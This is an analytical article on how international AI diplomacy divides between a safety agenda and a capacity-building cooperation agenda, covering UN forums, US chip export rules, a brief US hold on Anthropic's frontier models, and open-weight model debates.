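# The split between AI safety and AI cooperation in international diplomacy

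## The two agendas and the forums where they are negotiated

In international AI diplomacy, governments try to agree on how to develop, share and control artificial intelligence (AI). A few governments took an interest about a decade ago. Many more followed after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and in November 2023 Britain held a global AI summit at Bletchley Park, the first of a series. Governments now discuss AI at the United Nations, in the G7 group of wealthy democracies, in new bodies that China and the United States lead, and in many smaller groups.

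Two aims recur in these talks. The first, here called the safety agenda, is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, above all from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The second, the cooperation agenda, is to spread the benefits of AI to countries that lack the computers, skills and money to build it themselves. Nearly every government professes both, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, saw a split between the two agendas in the UN's consultations.

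### What each agenda would have states do

The best-known request on the safety side is that developers let a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine new models before public release. The United States has a roughly similar voluntary arrangement. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, and the order rules out any licence requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, so it is unclear what officials will do in the 30 days beyond deciding which models qualify. It is also unclear whether this arrangement will connect with the agreements that a separate US office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has made with five developers.

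Another standard request is incident reporting, in which companies or governments share records of AI failures and misuse so that other countries learn about a fault discovered in one. This works only if everyone defines an incident the same way. Even within the United States, California and New York have had to coordinate on what an "AI incident" is. The more demanding requests on the same agenda are joint risk assessments and, most demanding of all, limits on what developers may build or release.

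On the cooperation side, governments mostly want resources. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up a yearly UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, lists access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills for developing countries. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also demands financing and measurable progress.

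Diplomats call much of this capacity-building, meaning help that lets a country develop, use and govern AI itself. Capacity goes further than access to a foreign chatbot, because it means a country can train its own engineers, run models on its own machines and regulate them. The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", in a summary reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This agenda also includes an equal say in the rules. The UN's 40-member Scientific Panel on AI attributes part of the AI divide, the gap between countries that can shape the technology and those that cannot, to unequal influence over how AI develops.

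Both sets of requests apply mostly to the governments of the United States and China. According to the Panel, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The two governments would have to open their companies' models to inspection under the safety agenda, and share chips, models or money under the cooperation agenda.

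### Two words with several meanings

Diplomats use the word "cooperation" both for states working together on anything and for states sharing technology and its benefits. Only the second belongs to the cooperation agenda, and states can do plenty of joint work without such sharing. For example, the *Pax Silica Declaration* is the founding text of a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its signatories endorse working together to keep technology away from outsiders, by cooperating in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

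Both senses came up in one appearance by China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, in July 2024, which ABC News covered in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Fu thanked the United States for its part in a Chinese resolution on capacity-building and looked forward to closer cooperation. Although the two governments had worked together on a text about sharing, they disagreed about what to share with each other, and Fu strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

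"Safety" is harder to pin down. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, an opinion piece, argues that the term stretches from existential risk to bias, inequality and privacy, and that people who raise these concerns in the same meeting often talk past each other. In diplomatic texts at least three meanings matter:

- Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, for instance from an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon.
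- Everyday harm to users covers what AI products do to ordinary people. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, G7 leaders called for chatbots that suit a child's age and for joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
- National security concerns who holds the technology. In November 2026 ten governments signed a further Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes as an effort against unauthorised transfer or misuse.

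A security official may consider a model unsafe to sell to a rival even if it is harmless to its users. The safety agenda itself concerns serious harm from advanced AI, so it covers all catastrophic risk but only some of what falls under the other two headings. A model that finds flaws in hospital software could fall under any of the three. An export rule whose only purpose is to keep a commercial lead is not a safety measure in this sense, even if the minister announcing it calls it one.

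Part of Hung's complaint may be out of date. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed dialogue in July 2026 at which participants saw international forums converging on a common set of AI risks, partly because two large scientific reports covered similar ground. But the set ranges from job losses to biosecurity and gives delegates no guidance on which problem to take up first.

### What a signature commits a state to

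Much AI diplomacy produces declarations, which record what governments intend but create no legal duty. A state that ignores one damages its reputation at most. The wording is usually noncommittal. The Pax Silica signatories, for example, "encourage", "believe" and "seek", and will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The text of the 2026 New Delhi summit, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, explicitly describes the summit's guidelines and principles as voluntary and non-binding.

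A General Assembly resolution is a decision by a body in which every UN member has one vote. The Assembly can give orders to UN bodies, but on almost everything it can only make recommendations to states. In its 2025 resolution on AI, it established the Scientific Panel and decided to hold the Dialogue every year, and both happened. To fund them, it asked the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources" and only encouraged states and private donors to contribute. Adoption by consensus, without a vote, is common for such texts and commits the states that join it to little. A US-led resolution of March 2024 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI passed that way with more than 120 co-sponsors, and SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* notes that it is non-binding.

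Only a treaty creates legal duties between states, and only for those that consent to it. States often consent in two steps. A minister or envoy signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature. China has taken both steps for the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-initiated body based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it on July 16, 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), and China's legislature ratified it on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries were founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

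A binding agreement can still demand little of its members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from a European standards project in China, describes an agreement that creates a Council and a Secretariat and puts capacity-building first among the organisation's priorities. The note describes no obligation for members to test models or supply chips. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, instead adopted a binding framework convention on AI itself in 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it does not fit neatly into either agenda.

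### The main forums

The "dominant agenda" column is a judgement about emphasis, since almost every forum has some of both.

| Forum | Who belongs | Dominant agenda | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series (Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi; Geneva due in 2027) | Governments, companies and others at the host's invitation | Safety at first, development later | No |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All 193 UN members in the Dialogue; 40 experts in the Panel | Both | No |
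| Safety institutes' network | Government testing bodies from a small group of states | Safety | No |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU | Safety, mostly as user protection and security | No |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, China foremost | Cooperation | Yes, the founding treaty, for states that ratify it |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories of its declaration by August 2026, the US foremost | National security, with access for partners | No |
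| US-China talks | The two governments | Safety, mostly as avoiding military accidents | No treaty |
| Military forums | All UN members in the General Assembly; fewer elsewhere | Safety, as international security | Not the Assembly's resolutions |

Military AI has its own row because governments have separated it from civilian AI. The UN General Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and its separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes the civilian domain.

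Not every country that can take part in a forum attends. The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first session.

### How to tell whether there is a split

The wording of diplomatic texts on AI would suggest that there is no split between safety and capacity-building, whatever governments were actually doing. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly every national and international statement on AI is framed by the double aim of realising its benefits and managing its risks. The US-led UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 has safety in its title, but the United Nations reported at the time that the Assembly also resolved to bridge the AI divide. Three months later, the Assembly adopted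 a Chinese-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States and China each backed the other's resolution.

So a split has to show up in priorities, membership, money or timing.

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is the most direct evidence of a split available, but it comes only from those who chose to write in. It also compares governments with companies, researchers and campaigners, so it doesn't show whether rich and poor governments differ.

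Differences in membership do not by themselves prove a split between the two agendas. Kerry and colleagues defend the scatter of forums as a healthy network, in which different groups handle different jobs and one can fail without bringing down the rest. On that view, a safety club and a development club may simply be dividing the work. The case for a split is stronger if states that want both are shut out of one or have to choose. The evidence so far is mixed. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Within Pax Silica, participation varies by text. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 35 signatories for a statement on expanding access to AI and 25 for the supply-chain declaration, while ten governments signed the November text on protecting technology. The number of signatories falls as the subject gets more sensitive, but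 the ten signed at a "founders retreat", so the guest list may explain part of the drop.

Money is the hardest of the four to fake, if one looks at what governments have spent. In March 2026 the US State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article from a small outlet, drew on public records but could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had paid out. The money may still exist, since Tanner and colleagues describe the fund as drawing on an older semiconductor programme. The UN's 2025 resolution provides no dedicated budget for capacity-building.

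Timing means which promise falls due first. If governments must accept testing or limits now but will receive computing power at an unspecified later date, the agendas have split, even if one document contains both. The 2025 UN resolution does not show that pattern, because it sets deadlines for reports and meetings but not for safety measures or access to computing power.

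## Why governments rank the two agendas differently

In the UN's consultation, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN published this result through its telecommunications agency, the ITU, in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The announcement includes no percentages, no number of replies from each group and no explanation of how officials worked out the order. The form that respondents filled in is the best guide to what "first" means.

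### What the consultation measured

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reproduced the question in its reply. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", capacity-building, human rights, and the compatibility of countries' rules, and did not have to rank them. So "first" probably means that more governments ticked capacity-building than any other theme, and most of them may have ticked safety too. The UN could have described the result in the same words if 90% of governments had chosen capacity-building and 88% safety.

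The question was also about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", not just importance. A minister may believe that an engineered pandemic is the worst thing AI could cause and still tick capacity-building, because the ministry can start training civil servants next year. A campaign group has no civil servants to train, but it can press for safety rules. Some of the gap between governments and everyone else may therefore come from the different work they do.

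Anyone could reply, including individuals. The United Nations received 1,532 submissions, according to its *FAQ* on the Dialogue. Even if every UN member had sent one, governments would have supplied only about an eighth of them. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share.

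Because so many replies came from Asia and Africa, some of the groups that put safety first were probably working in developing countries, perhaps under governments that had other priorities. This makes it harder to read the result as rich countries wanting safety and poor ones wanting computers. Sorting the replies by region within each group would test this, and the UN has put them online.

The sample was also self-selected. A foreign ministry with a single official for all technology questions may well have missed the deadline, and the countries with the least institutional capacity are the most likely to be missing. The result is decent evidence of what the responding governments chose most often, but it can't show what all governments think, how strongly they hold their views, or what they would give up for them.

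### Why most governments have little hold on frontier safety

A government can make a frontier model safer only by getting the model's developer to change something, and few governments can do that. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), American institutions also produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

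The Panel probably drew its supercomputer shares from *AI Supercomputers*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The page gives about the same shares for May 2025, so the figures are well over a year old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) built the dataset from public information, which leaves out any machine whose owner has kept it secret. The shares also reflect where a machine is located, though its owner or the people renting time on it may be elsewhere. These limitations are unlikely to overturn a gap this large.

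Private companies own most of the important AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, the largest known public-sector one, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. The private sector also produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The United Nations Panel notes that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and when to release a model.

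The United States and China can still pass laws that bind the companies in their territory. The European Union has far less computing power, but a company that wants to sell to its 450 million people has to follow its AI Act. The Netherlands and Taiwan have influence through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and each company has at least 80% of its world market. Governments have used this influence mainly to control who gets chips.

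Paraguay has none of these levers. It could call for safety tests at the UN, but it would struggle to check the results. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the United Nations Panel. Even the government experts who do assess them mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Governments can also free-ride on other countries' safety work. If American officials stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, Paraguay is safer whether or not it helped pay for the tests. But other countries have little reason to train Paraguay's engineers. A finance ministry with a small budget would therefore be sensible to spend it on training engineers, even if its officials are quite worried about pathogens. This is a guess at how governments reason, though it fits the answers they gave.

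How a rule is drafted determines who pays to comply with it. A requirement to test the very largest models applies to a handful of American and Chinese companies, while a requirement for everyone who uses AI in medicine also applies to a clinic in Nairobi, which has to document a system it did not build and cannot inspect. Governments have costs too, since a safety institute has to compete with AI companies to hire specialists.

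### The case that safety rules protect the leaders

Some critics argue that rules made by a few states can lock in those states' lead. In their view, a testing requirement takes a larger share of a newcomer's budget, because testing a model costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand paying users or a hundred million. The United Nations Panel found that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluation methods, so the tests may also favor the companies already in the lead.

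Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A university in Addis Ababa cannot afford to train a frontier model, but it can adapt an open one to Amharic. It can also keep patients' records on its own computers, and the developer cannot later cut off its access. The same features worry safety officials, because a developer cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. A strict rule against misuse would therefore most restrict the kind of model that poorer countries find easiest to use.

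Governments usually make a milder complaint, that others wrote the rules without them. At a press appearance in Geneva, Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, described member states as "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations, *Media stakeout*, 2026). Developing countries as a bloc may have come closest to the stronger charge in the Havana Declaration of September 2023. The leaders of the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, used it to reject technological monopolies that hold back their development, but they were referring to technology in general and did not blame safety rules.

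Researchers and campaigners have been more direct about power. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that the spread of AI often worsens existing imbalances between Western countries and what they call the Global Majority, the marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil-society coalition, asked the UN in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm for AI. The phrase comes from environmental diplomacy and means that every country has duties, but those that did most to cause a problem and have the most money to fix it have more. For AI, that would probably mean strict duties for frontier states and their companies, and lighter duties and financial help for everybody else. A country could support strict safety rules on those terms without accepting equal costs.

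The usual evidence of exclusion is a 2024 count by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Park declaration. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them, and that only the seven G7 members had joined them all.

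It is no longer accurate to say that 118 countries are shut out of every major discussion, although people still quote that count. The United Nations Panel gave it as a current fact in July 2026 and credited it to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Since the total is identical two years later, this looks like a repetition of the old count. Meanwhile, 163 countries have sent delegations to the Global Dialogue. A seat there offers limited influence, because the United Nations says the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum and ends with a summary by its co-chairs.

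Critics also argue that going without AI is itself harmful. The United Nations Panel describes an AI system in India that has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of them from preventable blindness. If a rule had delayed that system by two years, some of those people would have lost their sight. A risk assessment that counts only the damage from releasing a model would leave out that harm. But India already had a care network to treat the patients the system flagged, so the case supports paying for clinics at least as much as it supports access to models.

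The weak point in the argument about entrenchment is that it depends heavily on which developers a rule covers. A requirement to test models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would not affect a Kenyan start-up, but requiring a licence from anyone who publishes or modifies a capable model would. Because most international texts on AI are not binding, there is little evidence so far of frontier safety rules holding a poorer country back, and the argument is mostly a prediction about rules that governments have yet to agree.

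### The reply that poorer countries are most exposed

Defenders of the safety agenda can answer that the countries with the least AI have the most to lose from its misuse. The United Nations Panel takes this view, citing these countries' limited local resilience and limited ability to contain damage. An AI system can put organizations at risk even if they had no part in building it. If it finds flaws in widely used software, a large bank with a security team may repair its systems within a day of the warning, while a provincial hospital with old software and no such team may still be open to attack months later.

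Safeguards can also work less well outside English. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and the people who design protections against misuse may not account for local habits. The Panel gives the example of fraud in East Africa carried out through mobile-money services in local languages. A company that tests its model only against English-language bank fraud could easily miss it.

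AI is already causing harm outside rich countries. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. Without a matching figure for richer countries, it is unclear whether children in the South suffer more of this abuse than others.

Aneja and Gupta have a different objection to the cooperation agenda. They think the UN assumes throughout its digital work that more access to AI is always desirable and that a lack of it is a deficit to be made up. In their view, the UN's focus on opportunities and capacity draws attention away from who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and from whether AI helps development at all. Their essay is a useful check on the habit of treating capacity-building as the demand of the Global South, where plenty of people are sceptical of it.

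Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Elsewhere, he said, the same technology can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed.

A country that is badly exposed to AI's risks has good reason to want safety rules, but it may also have grounds to distrust the rules that the leaders in AI write, and it isn't obliged to accept them. The two agendas also overlap in practice, because capacity includes the ability to regulate AI, which the United Nations Panel suggests national or regional safety institutes could help to build. A government that ticked capacity-building on the UN's form might have wanted a data centre or a team of testers who speak its languages.

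### Priorities that do not follow income

India comes closest to the expected pattern. Its technology ministry's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" among seven guiding principles. But they also recommend a national database of AI incidents and give a role to India's own safety institute, both part of the safety agenda.

Brazil fits this pattern less well. It chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, and in July the group's leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro that called for a central UN role in AI governance and wider access to AI for developing countries. But Brazil's Senate had voted in December 2024 for a domestic bill that bans some uses of AI and places stricter duties on high-risk ones, so senators evidently did not think strict rules were only for rich countries.

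The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is explicitly a development plan, and minimising risks is one of its five areas of focus. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* explains part of the thinking, though it does not speak for the Union. The submission, which followed consultations with experts working on the continent, states that the opportunities and challenges of AI for Africans differ from those elsewhere. On that view, a list of risks drawn up in London or San Francisco would need to be revised for use in Africa.

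Among the richer members, the European Union has gone furthest in turning safety into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Tanner and colleagues report that in Geneva the EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. It too considers its computing capacity small for an economy its size, and in 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

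Britain, which started the summit series with a meeting about catastrophic risk, has moved in a similar direction. In January 2025 its government promised to increase public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The institute still tests frontier models, but British ministers now talk about growth at least as much as about risk.

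Singapore's priorities are hard to explain by income alone. It is among the wealthiest countries in the world, and it backed the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for making AI systems safe. It also produced an *AI Playbook for Small States* with Rwanda in 2024 to help governments with few staff adopt and regulate AI. A small country without a frontier AI developer can want both safety research and practical help, whatever its income.

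Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue with López, held much the same view. He is the UN ambassador for Estonia, which moved its public services online early. He called the risks "very real" and wanted governments to manage them without stopping innovation, according to the UN transcript of his press appearance with López.

Dependence on other countries' models may explain these positions better than income does. Germany, Singapore and Kenya differ greatly in wealth, but all three rely heavily on models built by American or Chinese companies. Each has reasons to want those models tested and to want more capacity of its own. According to Tanner and colleagues, the representative of the United States, the richest country of all, stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty in Geneva rather than either of these aims.

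Alliances also include countries with different income levels. El Salvador joined the American-led Pax Silica in the same round as Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, less than two weeks before López opened the Dialogue as co-chair.

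## Where safety measures restrict access to AI

The safety and cooperation agendas conflict in substance when a measure meant to prevent harm works by denying people access to chips or models. Two large cases in 2026 were a US rule on the remote use of advanced chips and a US hold on one company's frontier models. Limits on publishing open-weight models are still mostly proposals, but they could matter more than either of these to countries that build no frontier models.

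### Chips and remote computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres in South-East Asia broke no law by selling computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent.

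The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed that route on November 19, 2026. The rule applied at once, although Garekar reported that it would take effect 90 days after publication. Data centres that already sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

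One part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This rating combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach the threshold. Officials decide applications case by case, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt.

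The other part covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor with these chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one.

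The Bureau's stated reason is that rented computing power could train models for military and intelligence work, including better weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. Some of these uses are catastrophic risks that the safety agenda also covers. But the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer needs a licence even if its safeguards are better than those of an American developer that doesn't. This makes it mainly a national security measure, though it may also reduce the risk of catastrophe if it keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading.

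American policy on Chinese access to AI chips has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Domestic politics probably explains some of the later tightening. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after press reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

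Malaysia has the most to lose, having attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit. Lenders reacted before the rule came out. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled.

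Forecasts of the eventual damage are much less certain. An unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen", while a property consultant in Johor said investors had become choosier but had not left. On December 6 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He was still negotiating and wanted the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN to take a common position.

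Most of these losses are commercial. A data centre that rents its chips to ByteDance brings Malaysia construction jobs and electricity sales, but it does little to help a Malaysian hospital run its own models. The five-country licence conflicts directly with the cooperation agenda, because a local company or university that wants its own advanced chips now needs permission from Washington. It can still get access by renting from an American cloud company, but this leaves it dependent. Singapore's government said it was exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with American officials. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, confirmed the talks. The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so its terms could still change.

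Malaysia has mostly complied. It told operators to follow the rule, and after Washington blacklisted the Singapore-based chip buyer Megaspeed and six related companies on November 24, Malaysia told operators not to host or serve any of them. The Bureau has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia is also considering a law that would let officials monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). American pressure prompted the proposal, but the law could also help Malaysia govern AI for its own purposes, since a government cannot easily regulate large models on its territory without knowing who is running them.

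### Who may use a frontier model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. According to GovConWire, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

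The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order that ruled out licences for frontier models. That order gave officials no way to stop a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) pointed out, but export law did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

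On June 26 the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, which is close to what a licensing office does.

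The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said they offered significant benefits for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. In The Irish Times, the policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them to defend their networks. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands spoke of a "wake-up call" and described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Some of the alarm came from competitors. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, calling the ban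 "a massive wake-up call".

The outage lasted under three weeks and did only modest harm in itself, and American customers suffered it too. The more lasting harm is that foreign buyers now know a Friday-evening order from Washington can cut them off without notice. The recorded complaints come mainly from rich allies, which can afford a second supplier or a model of their own. If a health ministry in a poor country had built a service on Fable 5, it would have faced the same outage with fewer alternatives.

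The hold was also poorly suited to the danger. A flaw in a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a ban by nationality would have left much of the risk in place even if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. The company later took two steps that suited the problem better and don't keep anyone from using the model. It published criteria for judging how serious a bypass is, including how much capability an attacker gains and how easily others could find the same method, and it invited outside researchers to report flaws through the reporting platform HackerOne.

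The government has a case, since officials who hear of a dangerous flaw may have to act before they know how bad it is, and 18 days is quick for a security review. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible because researchers regularly find ways around new models' safeguards.

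Companies also restrict access by country. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### Open-weight models

US export rules do not specifically restrict publishing a model's weights. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled some weights, but only those of closed models, which developers do not publish. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and its November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights and most of the other provisions.

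For now, most of the restriction comes from companies. Most American frontier developers keep their weights secret, whereas Chinese companies publish many of theirs and are seeking wide adoption abroad with cheaper models. Those models have gained users even among American companies, ABC News reports. On September 15, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to counter China. ("Open-source" is the usual press term for open-weight models, although developers often keep the training data and code private.)

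The safety case for limiting access is mostly about whether a mistake can be undone after release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached it through the company's own service. If it had published the weights, there would have been copies on machines around the world, and no order could have recalled them. Officials would therefore have to judge an open-weight model before its release, using the tests available at the time.

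Governments that depend on foreign AI can see the same permanence as a benefit, because nobody can cut off a model that they run themselves. The June hold made that protection look more valuable. A ban on new open releases would leave existing copies working, but users of free models would fall further behind with each new generation, while customers who could pay for a closed service would keep up.

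Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with a published model than with existing tools. If a new open model is no better at designing pathogens than last year's, banning it would deprive poorer countries of considerable benefits while preventing very little harm. If it is much better, the harm from one release could outweigh years of benefits. Marginal risk differs from model to model, which favours testing each one before publication over banning or permitting them all.

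A ban on open releases would also achieve little if only one frontier state adopted it. If the United States did so, a developer in Kenya could download a Chinese model instead, and the Chinese company would gain the user. Bessent's remark suggests that competition is pushing the American government towards more open releases. Poorer countries benefit from that rivalry, but it also exposes them to models that either side releases in a hurry.

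The chip rule may also affect open models. It is meant to make training harder for Chinese companies, some of which publish their models. If it works, countries that use those models will probably get weaker ones or wait longer for them. Malaysia's investment figures do not reflect this effect.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to combine restriction and cooperation in an essay published over the weekend of September 12–13, 2026. ABC News reports that he called for slower AI development on safety grounds and wanted the United States to slow China's progress too, partly by keeping US restrictions on chip sales. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

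China's foreign ministry answered on the Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The word "fearmongering" suggests that the ministry objected to the warnings about AI as well as to the restrictions.

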